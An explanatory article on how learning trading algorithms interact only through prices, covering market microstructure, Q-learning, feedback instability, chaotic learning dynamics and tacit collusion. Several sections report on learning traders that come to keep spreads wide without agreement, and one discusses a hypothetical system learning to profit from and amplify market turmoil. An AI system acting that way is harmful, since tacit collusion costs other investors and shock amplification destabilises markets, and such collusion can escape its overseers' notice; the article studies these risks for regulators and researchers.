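# Collective behaviour of learning trading systems in a shared market

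## What does it mean for learning traders to interact only through a market?

A learning trading system is software that chooses trades by a rule it has learned from data or experience, rather than one a person wrote. Trading firms and hedge funds already run such systems in share, currency and futures markets, mostly under human supervision, and researchers have built many more in simulated markets. These systems can affect each other without exchanging messages, because each one's trades move the prices that the others trade at and learn from. Indirect interaction is influence that passes only through prices, quotes and completed trades.

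Economists, computer scientists and financial regulators study learning traders that interact only through a market because they could produce emergent behaviour, meaning a market-wide pattern that nobody designed any single trader to produce. Two such patterns get most of the attention. In one, called tacit cooperation, the traders come to earn more than competition would allow, at the expense of other investors and without any agreement. In the other, their reactions to one another's trades turn a small price move into a large one.

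### Orders, spreads and prices

Most large share and futures markets run on an order book, a live list of offers to buy and sell. A trader can post an offer at a stated price and wait, or send an order that trades immediately against offers already waiting. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes electronic books as processing each order the instant it arrives, under price-time priority, which means that the best price trades first and, among equal prices, the earliest offer trades first. A very small book might look like this.

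| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at £9.99 | 200 shares at £10.01 |
| 500 shares at £9.98 | 300 shares at £10.02 |
| 400 shares at £9.96 | 500 shares at £10.04 |

The spread is the gap between the best price for buying and the best price for selling, here 2p. If a trader sends an order to buy 600 shares immediately, it takes all 200 at £10.01, all 300 at £10.02 and 100 of those at £10.04, for an average of £10.02. The cheapest remaining offer is then £10.04, so the trade has raised the best buying price by 3p, which is its price impact. Liquidity is how easily one can trade without much price impact. With ten times as many shares at each price, the whole order would have filled at £10.01 and the best buying price would not have changed.

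Many of the waiting offers belong to market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread when customers trade on both sides. Their main risk is a customer who knows more than they do. In a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom, which Aldridge retells, the spread compensates them for that risk. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth £9.90 or £10.10, and one customer in ten knows which. The other nine are noise traders, who are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Then 55% of purchases happen when the share is worth £10.10, because the informed customers buy only in that case. To break even, a market maker must therefore sell at 0.55 × £10.10 + 0.45 × £9.90 = £10.01 and, by the same reasoning, buy at £9.99. If three customers in ten are informed, the break-even spread widens from 2p to 6p.

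Competition should keep market makers' spreads near that break-even spread. If they all quoted 6p when 2p would cover their losses, they would earn a supra-competitive profit, which is more than independent, competing traders would earn in equilibrium.

The other classic model, published by Kyle in the same year, has an informed trader who hides orders among those of noise traders, while a market maker sets the price from the total. In its simplest form the price moves in proportion to that total:

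$$\Delta p = \lambda\,(x + u)$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the change in price, $x$ is the informed trader's order (positive for a purchase, negative for a sale), $u$ is the noise traders' combined order, and $\lambda$ is the price impact of one share. The model also illustrates price informativeness, which is how much an observer can learn about an asset's value from its price. If the informed trader keeps $x$ small, noise makes up more of the total order, and the price is less informative.

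Informed traders are one kind of speculator, a trader who hopes to profit from price changes. *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech by Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, divides speculators by what they study. A value trader looks for information about an asset's worth that the price does not reflect. A flow-analysis trader studies supply and demand, including who must sell soon and how others will react. The two can push a price in opposite directions. When an asset is already cheap but more selling looks likely, the value trader buys, while the flow-analysis trader sells and pushes the price further below fair value. Hall concedes that real traders mix the two styles.

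### How software learns to trade

The most established method is supervised prediction. A model receives many past examples, each pairing market data with the price that followed, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error, usually measured as the average squared error. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), many trading strategies are based on such a price prediction, with further layers for managing risk and choosing how long to hold a position. The models range from linear statistical models to decision trees and neural networks. Because a supervised model learns from past data, nothing it does during training can change the prices it learns from.

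Reinforcement learning drops the ready-made answers. The system acts, receives a reward (for a trader, usually profit), and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most of it. Many of the market simulations use a simple version called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. After every step it revises one entry in its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

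Here $s$ is the situation, such as the last price move and the number of shares held, and $a$ is the action taken, such as "buy 100". $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of all the reward, now and later, that follows from taking $a$ in $s$. The arrow means "replace the old estimate with". The reward just received is $r$, and the next situation is $s'$. $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the highest estimate among the actions $a'$ available in $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate.

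Suppose the system estimates that buying is worth £1.00. It buys, earns £2.00, and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimate of £1.50. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the experience is worth 2.00 + 0.9 × 1.50 = £3.35, which is £2.35 more than the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the system raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to £1.235. The formula has no term for other traders, so their actions affect the update only through $r$ and $s'$.

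A system that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so it also needs exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best. A common method is to pick a random action a small share of the time and lower that share as training goes on. In a market, these random actions are real orders that also move prices, so they become part of what every other system learns from.

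A table works only when there are few situations. An order book can take more forms than any table could list, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which uses layers of adjustable weights to estimate the value of each action in a given situation. One experience then shifts the estimates for many similar situations at once, which speeds up learning but makes it harder for a human to explain the system's actions. The Bank of England warns that networks meant to trade autonomously need far more good data than simpler models and can perform in unexpected ways in market conditions unlike those they trained on.

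The newest kind of learning trader makes its decisions with a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, survey 185 studies and describe a common loop. The system takes in prices, news and sometimes charts, consults a memory of earlier decisions, reasons in words about what to trade, places an order, and records the outcome in its memory. Some of these traders learn by changing the model's weights. Others keep the weights fixed and adapt through what the model reads before each decision, including notes on its own past trades. Xia and colleagues count 80 of the studies as "closed-loop" tests of systems that trade, but their definition includes trials on recorded prices, in which the trader receives the outcome of its trades but its orders never reach the market.

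### The loop that runs through the price

In a live market both halves are present. Every trade in a continuous order book, as Aldridge puts it, is a price that others can observe and act on. Kyle's equation shows what this does to learning. Put two learning systems in the market, A and B, with orders $x_A$ and $x_B$, and let A be holding $h$ shares while the orders arrive. The gain on A's holding is

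$$h\,\Delta p = h\,\lambda\,(x_A + x_B + u)$$

Trader A's reward depends partly on trader B's order. B chose that order using a rule it had learned from its earlier rewards, which depended partly on A's earlier orders.

Suppose trader A makes an exploratory purchase and the price rises slightly. Trader B has learned to buy after a rise, so B buys and pushes the price up again. A's shares are now worth more, so A raises its estimate of the value of buying in that situation. A would have received the same reward if good news had raised the price, and it cannot tell the two cases apart from its profit alone. A buys more often, which gives B more rises to follow. Suppose A then discovers that it earns more by selling to B just as B's purchases push the price up. B now loses money by following rises, so its estimates for doing so fall and it stops. A is left with estimates that were accurate only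 while B followed rises.

Human traders have always influenced one another through prices too. Learning systems differ mostly in degree. They can adjust automatically and quickly, without anyone having to form a view about what the other side is doing, and many of them may have learned from the same data.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for concern can be put in five steps.

1. Each learning trading system adjusts its behaviour to market outcomes, such as prices and its own profits.
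2. Its trades alter those outcomes for the other systems.
3. So what each system learns depends on what the others are learning.
4. The joint result may be cooperation or instability that nobody chose.
5. A test of one system alone does not reveal that result.

The first premise holds for a system that keeps learning while it trades. It also holds for a supervised model that its owners retrain on newer prices, although that model changes only when they retrain it. It fails for a model that nobody retrains. The second premise depends on how much the system trades. A hundred shares make no difference in a market that trades millions, so the designer of a very small system can reasonably treat the price as given. This is less reasonable if many small systems follow similar rules, because their orders add up. If the first two premises hold, the third follows.

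The fourth claim should draw the most disagreement. It says what "may" happen, and logic alone can't show that it does, since mutual adjustment might just as well end in ordinary competition. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which traders bid at random, barred only from loss-making trades. The market still captured nearly as much of the available gains from trade as it did with human traders, mostly because of its rules. Aldridge replies that this result is reassuring only if traders' errors are independent, and learning systems trained on similar data, or running the same underlying model, may share theirs. The reply seems right, but it only removes a reason for reassurance. Whether learning traders actually cooperate or destabilise prices is an empirical question, and so far most of the answers come from simulations.

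The fifth premise depends on what the test contains. Strategies are usually tested with a backtest, which runs them on recorded past prices that cannot react to their orders. A test that includes other traders who react but do not learn would be better, but it would still leave out the third premise.

British regulators accept much of this. The Bank of England wrote in 2025 that risks can build up from the collective behaviour of firms even when each firm manages its own risks well, and that collusion might emerge from trading models without their human managers intending it or knowing about it. In *The Mills Review*, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK markets, expects risk to shift from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm as AI moves from recommending actions to taking them.

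### Val and Flo

Hall's May 2024 speech is still the clearest official statement of the concern. It centres on two imagined traders, both deep neural networks.

Val trades on value. Its developers train it on historical prices and all readable data relevant to what assets are worth, until it is in effect a simulation of the market. They then add limits on risk and losses, and tune it with human feedback. Val outperforms human value traders in calm times, so capital moves to Val and the humans leave. Prices become more accurate, which Hall considers a real benefit, but he fears that the market also becomes brittle. As more money follows one strategy, each user must borrow more to maintain returns. Once the industry has agreed on the best way to build such a model, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different one, so models like Val buy and sell together. Hall compares this with the late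 1990s, when the hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel laureates, came close to collapse after the Asian and Russian crises.

Hall imagines Flo, a system that trades on other traders' flows. It learns by reinforcement alongside other networks that are also acting and learning, so their behaviour shapes its weights. He concludes that Flo and similar systems may settle into cooperation, since in a repeated game it often pays to cooperate until somebody stops. He also suggests Flo may learn that turmoil is profitable, which would give it an incentive to amplify any shock. This incentive could stay hidden on ordinary days.

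Flo fits the five premises much better than Val does. Most of Hall's worries about Val come from sameness, because a thousand copies of one frozen model would sell together in a crisis even if none had ever learned from the others. Flo behaves as it does only because of what it learned from the traders around it. The two dangers need different remedies, but official statements since the speech have tended to treat them as a single problem of AI in markets.

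Hall calls the speech an extended thought experiment and the views his own. His intuition is that Val's spread would make markets more uniform, but he allows that a population of different Vals might be as diverse as the humans they replaced. He stresses that he is describing possible future systems, "rather than anything I am seeing in the market today".

### How far learning systems trade today

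Hall had good grounds for that caveat in 2024. He cites a survey by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, of proprietary traders, which are firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was already common among them, but it was mostly supervised learning that used linear and logistic regression on the state of the order book, recent trends and volatility. Neural networks were not the norm. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising later.

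A year later the Bank of England found a wider mix of techniques among high-frequency firms and systematic hedge funds. They were using tree-based models and some neural networks, generally built in-house. The neural networks were used largely within rule-based systems with a human in the loop. No single technique consistently beat the rest. Firms were experimenting with networks that could trade on their own, but these did not appear to be widely used in production.

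AI adoption in general has since risen, but autonomous trading has not kept pace. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey UK financial firms every two years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms were using AI. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that the fourth survey (Bank of England, 2026), published under the same title in late October, put the figure at 86%, with autonomous trading and execution still limited. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a *Financial Times* story with more detail. About 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, software that can take actions towards a goal, but only 2% gave those agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within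 the next year. According to the same report, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

Traders give a similar picture in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, pointing to the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. Traders have an obvious interest in believing that they won't be replaced soon, but the firms' own answers support their view.

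Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament in April (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). She reported no sign that financial firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The Bank was already working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents might herd, or make the same trades at about the same time. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was citing recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and "multi-agent dynamics" are hard to control. The Bank's policy committee also considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

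These figures are limited evidence. About 100 firms completed the whole UK questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. A question about autonomous agents also leaves out the supervised models that have informed trading decisions for years. Those models count as learning trading systems because their owners retrain them on prices that other firms' models helped to set. The survey covers only firms that the two British authorities regulate. For information about other traders, the Bank relies on what market participants tell it in meetings.

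## Why can the market's behaviour not be read off from each trader's?

A market can behave quite unlike any of the traders in it, even if none of them learns. Suppose N traders follow the same fixed rule. For every £1 that the price has just risen, each buys k shares, and for every £1 that it has just fallen, each sells k shares. Each share traded moves the price by λ. A rise of £1 then leads to purchases of Nk shares, which raise the price by a further λNk. The traders respond to that second rise too, so a third follows, λNk times as large as the second. Writing g for λNk, a shock of £1 produces a total move of

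$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

as long as g is below 1. With λ = 0.1 and k = 1, the totals are:

| Number of traders | g | Total move after a £1 shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | £1.11 |
| 5 | 0.5 | £2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | £5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | £10 |
| 11 | 1.1 | No limit |

With eleven traders, each move is 10% larger than the one before, and after ten rounds of buying the price is more than £18 higher, though real traders would run out of money before long. Tested alone, one of these traders adds 11p to a £1 shock, which looks harmless. But the amount of instability a trader adds depends on how many others are in the market. When eight are already trading, an identical ninth adds £5, because its purchases set off purchases by the other eight.

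Traders with other rules also change the sum. If eight contrarians, who each sell one share for every £1 rise, join the eleven trend followers, g falls to 0.3 and the market is stable. Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* analyses a richer market of this kind, in which trend followers created short-term trends but longer-term oscillations. Traders who bought below an asset's value and sold above it did not necessarily make the price track that value.

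Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, write that one cannot deduce emergent behaviour from a system's single components. Their claim concerns components taken one at a time. Anyone who knew all eleven rules and the value of λ could have predicted the runaway price with a line of algebra, but nobody could have predicted it from one trader's rule, however thoroughly they studied it.

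Data about the whole market can hide the feedback too. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) models a cryptocurrency exchange on which a formula sets the price. Followers buy one unit after a rise and sell one after a fall, and contrarians do the opposite. A market with only followers has the same volatility, trading volume and frequency of large losses as one with only the same number of contrarians. But if the traders move the price as much as a typical piece of news does, a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average among followers and 1.2 among contrarians. To tell the markets apart, a regulator would have to check how often a fall follows a fall. For an effect on the price that large, 27 periods are enough to be right 95% of the time, compared with about 2,700 for an effect a tenth as large.

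Watching a single follower would give a misleading picture of the market. In Aldridge's model, a follower sells half of its maximum holding after each fall, so it is out of the market after two falls and its own bad spells are short. But these sales make the market's bad spells longer.

### When the other traders are learning too

If the traders followed fixed rules, an outsider who knew enough could calculate the market's behaviour from those rules. Learning makes this harder because the values of N and k keep changing, partly in response to each other.

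In the earlier example of two traders, A's estimates went out of date when B stopped following rises, and such errors can take a long time to correct. In the market with eight trend followers, anyone who buys a share just after a £1 rise gains another £4. If a ninth trader uses Q-learning and treats each purchase as a separate trade, it will learn to value such a purchase at about £4. If the eight then learn to stop following rises, the same purchase gains nothing, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the ninth trader still values it at £1.39 after ten more purchases.

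Researchers call the underlying problem non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. A single learner can also face a changing environment, for example when it forecasts electricity demand in a warming climate. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) separates the two cases. The climate warms regardless of what the forecaster learns, but other traders change because of what the first trader has learned. The effect is stronger when learners know less about one another's strategies, and trading firms keep theirs secret.

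The best-known guarantee for Q-learning assumes that this does not happen. The learner's estimates converge to the true values if it keeps trying every action in every situation, its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the environment is a Markov decision process. In such a process, the chances of each reward and each next situation depend only on the present situation and the action, and never change. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a learner among other agents meets this last condition exactly when the others are frozen rather than learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that a learner's expected return can change even when its own strategy and the rules of the game stay the same.

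When the guarantee no longer holds, the traders might still settle, but there is no proof that they will. Researchers have found ways to restore a guarantee, but these have demanding requirements. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) describes a scheme in which all the learners hold their strategies constant during shared phases, so that each can measure its options accurately. Competing trading firms are unlikely to agree to that. Garrido-Merchán also points to impossibility results about Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In broad classes of learning rules that ignore the other players' payoffs, no rule is certain to reach such an equilibrium in every game.

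### Learning that never settles

Two players and a children's game are enough to produce chaos. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two reinforcement learners playing rock–paper–scissors. Each player chooses move $i$ with probability $p_i$, which changes over time as follows:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

Here $u_i$ is what the move earns on average against the opponent's current probabilities, and $\bar u$ is the average over all the player's moves. So a move that does better than average becomes more common. Simple forms of reinforcement learning approach this equation as their steps become very small.

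In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. If a tie pays nothing, the players' probabilities circle around the equilibrium in regular loops and never reach it. Sato and colleagues then let one player win a small amount on ties and the other lose the same amount, which keeps the game zero-sum. With a tie worth 0.25, some starting points led to chaos, in which a tiny difference between two paths grows exponentially. In one set of runs, the first player began by playing rock half the time and paper between 1% and 5% of the time. Starting with paper at 1%, 2% or 3% led to chaos, while 4% and 5% led to regular motion. With a tie worth 0.5, 4% also led to chaos. The players still earned on average exactly what they would have earned at the equilibrium, though with larger swings, so chaos in what traders do need not lower their average earnings.

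Rock–paper–scissors has three moves, and a trader has thousands. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, therefore gave each of two players 50 moves and drew the payoffs at random. Their players give every move a score $Q_i$ and play high-scoring moves more often:

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-m)\,Q_i + u_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

The memory loss $m$ is the share of the old score that a player forgets at each step, and the intensity of choice $\beta$ sets how strongly a player favours the move with the higher score. If one move steadily earns one unit more than another, its lead in score builds up to $1/m$, and the player ends up choosing it $e^{\beta/m}$ times as often. With $\beta$ = 0.01, that is 2.7 times as often when $m$ = 0.01 and about 22,000 times as often when $m$ = 0.001. A player with a long memory therefore commits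 almost entirely to whatever has been working, which gives the opponent a strong reason to change.

The simulations were consistent with this. Strategies settled when memory was short and the game was close to zero-sum. When memory was long and the two players' payoffs were unrelated, the strategies cycled or became chaotic, often in so many dimensions that they were effectively random. Payoffs then fluctuated in bursts separated by quiet periods, much as price changes do in real markets. Experiments with people suggest a ratio of $m$ to $\beta$ of about 0.03, which could put human players in the chaotic region too, although Galla and Farmer warn that those experiments used much smaller games.

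These results offer limited reassurance about markets because they cover only two players, even though trading between speculators is close to zero-sum. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extends the same learning rule to more players. In a two-player zero-sum game, chaos appears only as memory loss approaches zero, but with three or more players it appears over a range of memory lengths. As the number of players grows, the range of conditions in which they reliably reach a single equilibrium shrinks towards nothing.

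It is unclear how far this carries over to markets. The players in these models can see what every move would have earned, while a trader sees only the result of the trade it made. Random payoffs also describe a market poorly, because one price links all traders' profits. In at least one game, the choice of learning rule made little difference. *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026) compares gradient ascent, which moves each player's strategy in the direction that raises its payoff, with independent Q-learners in a game where players choose positions on a line to capture resources. With three players, the symmetric equilibrium broke down when each player's competitive reach fell to about 0.188 under gradient ascent and 0.169 under Q-learning.

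Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Markets*, come closer to the present subject, because the firms in their model affect one another only through a price. There are $n$ identical firms, which choose how much of one good to make, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm uses gradient ascent: it works out how a little more output would change its profit, and adjusts its output by that slope times a step size $\eta$. If all of them start with the same output $x$, and each unit costs $c$ to make, the rule becomes

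$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\left(\frac{n-1}{n^2 x} - c\right)$$

Cheung and colleagues prove that chaos occurs once the step size reaches $3(n-1)/(n^2c^2)$, where $n$ is the number of firms and $c$ is the unit cost. With a unit cost of 1, the threshold is 0.75 for two firms, 0.27 for ten and 0.03 for a hundred. A market with a step size of 0.1 therefore settles with two firms but becomes chaotic with a hundred. As with the trend followers, adding firms destabilises the market although no firm has changed its rule.

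Suppose two firms each jump straight to the best output given what the other has just produced. The market becomes unstable when one firm's costs are more than about 5.83 times the other's, so nobody can tell whether it is stable from one firm's costs alone. By contrast, the market always converges to equilibrium when small firms take prices as given and spend on each good in proportion to what it last earned them. The instability comes from each firm trying to exploit its own influence on the price while all the others do the same.

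These firms are producers rather than traders, but a model of an asset market gives a similar result. In *Statistical mechanics of asset markets with private information*, prices converge when the agents learn very slowly. When they learn faster, price fluctuations grow roughly in proportion to the learning rate, although average prices stay the same.

### Three kinds of unpredictable behaviour

People who call interacting algorithms unpredictable often conflate three different ideas. Nisan and Zerah (2026) note in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that some authors have even used "chaos" for outcomes that are merely bad for society.

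Noise traders' orders and the learners' exploration are random, so they differ from one run of a simulation to the next. Nobody can predict the outcome of a given run, but many runs will show how likely each outcome is.

Chaotic behaviour does not require chance. In Cheung and colleagues' model, if two firms with a unit cost of 1 and a step size of 0.77 both start with an output of 0.300, their output is 0.11 twelve steps later. If both start at 0.301, it is 0.31. Anyone who knew the starting point exactly could calculate the path, but a small measurement error soon ruins the forecast. Real markets contain both chance and feedback. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos can arise even when two players have two moves each, and that it remains well defined when there is noise.

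A system's behaviour can also be regular and still surprise the people who built it. When the step size is reduced to 0.755, the two firms end up repeating outputs of about 0.44, 0.11 and 1.01 from almost any common starting point. Nothing in the instruction to move towards higher profit suggests this three-step cycle. The step size is still above the threshold for chaos, so the theorem guarantees that erratic paths exist, but a typical starting point need not lead to one. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) gives a trading example, in which one learning trader among retail traders who follow the herd settles into a regular four-phase cycle. A different kind of neural network produced the same pattern, so the cycle seems to come from how trades move the price, not from the trader's design.

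The argument about learning traders depends only on this last kind. It is that the joint result may be something nobody would expect from studying each trader, even if that result is stable and repeats every time. Examples are the runaway price with eleven traders and tacit cooperation, in which the traders settle down, but at the wrong prices. Chaos would support the further claim that even a perfect simulation of the whole market could not forecast its path for long. That may well be true, but the case for concern does not depend on it. Erratic strategies also need not make prices erratic, since many traders' changes can cancel out.

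### Where learning does settle

Many learning rules do reach an equilibrium, and for some classes of game there are proofs. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* cites a modified form of Q-learning that converges in potential games and weakly acyclic games. In a potential game, a single quantity, the same for all players, rises whenever any player improves their own payoff. In a weakly acyclic game, some series of improvements by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium from any starting point.

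Even in a potential game, the speed of learning can affect whether players reach an equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a potential game in which a large population repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two roads, and each option gets worse as more people choose it. The players shift towards whichever option has been better, some quickly and some slowly. If all of them learn slowly enough, they converge to an equilibrium. If all of them learn fast enough, and the two options are not equally good, their behaviour becomes chaotic. A larger population has the same effect as faster learning, because it increases the differences between the options that players react to.

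Even when traffic is chaotic, the share of people on each road, averaged over time, exactly equals its equilibrium value, so a long-run average can be easy to forecast when next week's traffic is not. But people are worse off than at the equilibrium, because a road that is overcrowded one day and empty the next causes more total delay than one with steady traffic. In rock–paper–scissors, by contrast, chaos left average winnings unchanged.

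Slow learning would therefore remove much of the danger in these models, but it is hard to see who would enforce it. Cheung and colleagues note that firms may choose large steps out of greed for quick profit, and that a central planner who kept the steps small would be out of place in such an economy. A trading firm that adapts more slowly than its rivals also risks losing money to them.

The outcome can sometimes be predicted when every player is a "domination-avoiding" learner, which Nisan and Zerah define as one that almost never picks an action if some other action has nearly always done better. Many standard algorithms meet this definition. Such players learn to discard any action that is worse than another whatever the opponents do, then any action that has become worse now that those are gone, and so on. In some games this process leaves only the equilibrium. In one of them, a standard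 model of two sellers competing on price, the learners end up close to the competitive price.

Trading in a financial market may not be a game of this sort, or a potential game. The theorem also does not cover Q-learning, the rule used in many of the market simulations, when it gives weight to later rewards. A domination-avoiding learner has to give up an action that keeps earning less now than an alternative, but a Q-learner may keep choosing that action if it has learned that the alternative leads to a situation in which everyone earns less.

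## How can traders that never communicate come to cooperate?

A trader has a reason to turn down extra profit today if taking it would cost more later. Suppose two market makers compete for 100 orders a period, and whichever quotes the narrower spread gets all of them. If both quote a spread that earns 4 cents an order, each handles 50 orders and makes $2. If one cuts its spread to earn 3 cents an order, it takes all 100 orders and makes $3, while the other makes nothing. If they undercut each other until both earn 1 cent an order, each makes $0.50. Neither can then do better alone, because a wider spread would attract no orders and a spread one cent narrower would earn nothing.

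If the two met only once, each would gain by undercutting the 4-cent spread. But they meet every period, so each can follow a rule that depends on the past: quote 4 cents until somebody undercuts, then quote 1 cent for ever. Let γ be the discount factor, which does the same job here as in the Q-learning formula. Cooperating is worth 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, or 2/(1 − γ). Undercutting is worth $3 now and $0.50 in every later period. In general, if each trader earns $C$ from cooperating, $U$ from undercutting and $P$ during the punishment, cooperation pays when

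$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; U + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma \;\ge\; \frac{U-C}{U-P}.$$

Here the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. A trader that values a dollar next period at 40 cents or more today does better by keeping the wide spread. This is tacit collusion in the strict sense, because the prospect of punishment keeps the spread wide.

Cooperation is harder with more market makers, because each one's share of the orders shrinks while an undercutter still takes them all. The threshold for γ rises to 0.63 with three market makers, 0.73 with four and 0.90 with ten. The punishment doesn't have to last forever, though. With two market makers, a single period at 1 cent deters undercutting if γ is at least 0.67, and two periods do so if γ is at least 0.46.

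For traders that update their quotes many times a second, next period's profit is worth almost exactly as much as this period's, so impatience is unlikely to stop them from cooperating. Finding the cooperative arrangement is harder, because quoting 1 cent forever is also an equilibrium, and the formula doesn't show how traders that never communicate would reach one rather than the other.

### When nobody can see who undercut

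The rule above also requires each trader to notice when the other has undercut. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. The price depends on total output and random swings in demand. Each firm holds back its output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price. All the firms then compete for a fixed number of periods before holding back again.

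Weak demand can also push the price below the trigger, so price wars break out even though nobody has cheated. The firms in the model know that nobody has cheated, because each can work out that cheating is unprofitable for the others. They still have to start a price war, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

Noise weakens such a scheme. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and that the market makers can detect each other's quotes only through a public price signal, which looks bad in 5% of periods even when both cooperate. If undercutting raises that chance to 30%, a punishment of four periods is just long enough to deter it. The traders then cooperate for 20 periods on average and fight for four. They spend a sixth of their time in price wars even though neither has undercut the other, and their average profit falls from $2 to $1.75. If undercutting raises the chance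 only to 10%, even the threat of a permanent price war doesn't deter it, because undercutting mostly goes unpunished and false alarms disrupt cooperation anyway.

Green and Porter thought their model fitted the American railways of the 1880s well. The estimates they cite imply about one price war a year, each lasting ten weeks. But the railways had a cartel, and Green and Porter thought trigger prices were so intricate that it was natural to assume firms had explicitly agreed on them.

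Trading faster does not solve the problem and may make it worse. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2004) proves that two firms cannot collude at all under three conditions: the price depends only on their total supply, they can respond quickly to news, and information about cheating arrives continuously rather than in jumps. When firms react to every small move in a noisy price, each move contains very little information, so they start too many price wars by mistake. Kyle's market, where the price depends on the total of all orders, meets the first condition. An order book in which traders can see each new quote probably fails the third, since a rival's narrower quote appears all at once.

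### Cooperation without a threat

Traders can also end up at the wide spread without having learned to punish anything. Give the two market makers only two choices, 4 cents and 3 cents. Each one's profit is then:

| Own spread | Rival quotes 4 cents | Rival quotes 3 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | $2.00 | $0 |
| 3 cents | $3.00 | $1.50 |

A quote of 3 cents earns more whatever the rival does. Suppose both traders use Q-learning, count only immediate profit and keep no record of past quotes. Without that record, neither can punish the other for undercutting.

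Bad luck during exploration can still keep them at 4 cents. Suppose trader A values the wide spread at $2.00 and tries 3 cents in the same period as B. A makes $1.50, although it would have made $3.00 in almost any other period. If a few such coincidences leave A's estimate for 3 cents below $2.00 when exploration ends, A will never try 3 cents again, so it will never correct the estimate. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can get stuck this way, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices, and gives a lower limit on the probability that they do.

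Cooperation can survive even if the traders never stop exploring. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that two such learners go through cycles, which in the market makers' case would run as follows:

1. Both quote 4 cents. Occasional experiments with 3 cents bring in $3.00, so the estimate for 3 cents slowly rises.
2. One trader's estimate for 3 cents overtakes its estimate for 4 cents, and it switches. The other loses its orders and soon switches too.
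3. Both now earn $1.50. They quote 3 cents nearly all the time, so their estimates for it fall quickly. They seldom try 4 cents, so their estimates for it barely change and still reflect the period when both were quoting it.
4. The estimate for 3 cents drops below the estimate for 4 cents. Both traders return to the wide spread at about the same time, and the cycle starts again.

The two traders experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each one's profit depends on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling. Neither trader spends long enough quoting 4 cents against a rival at 3 cents to learn how little that earns.

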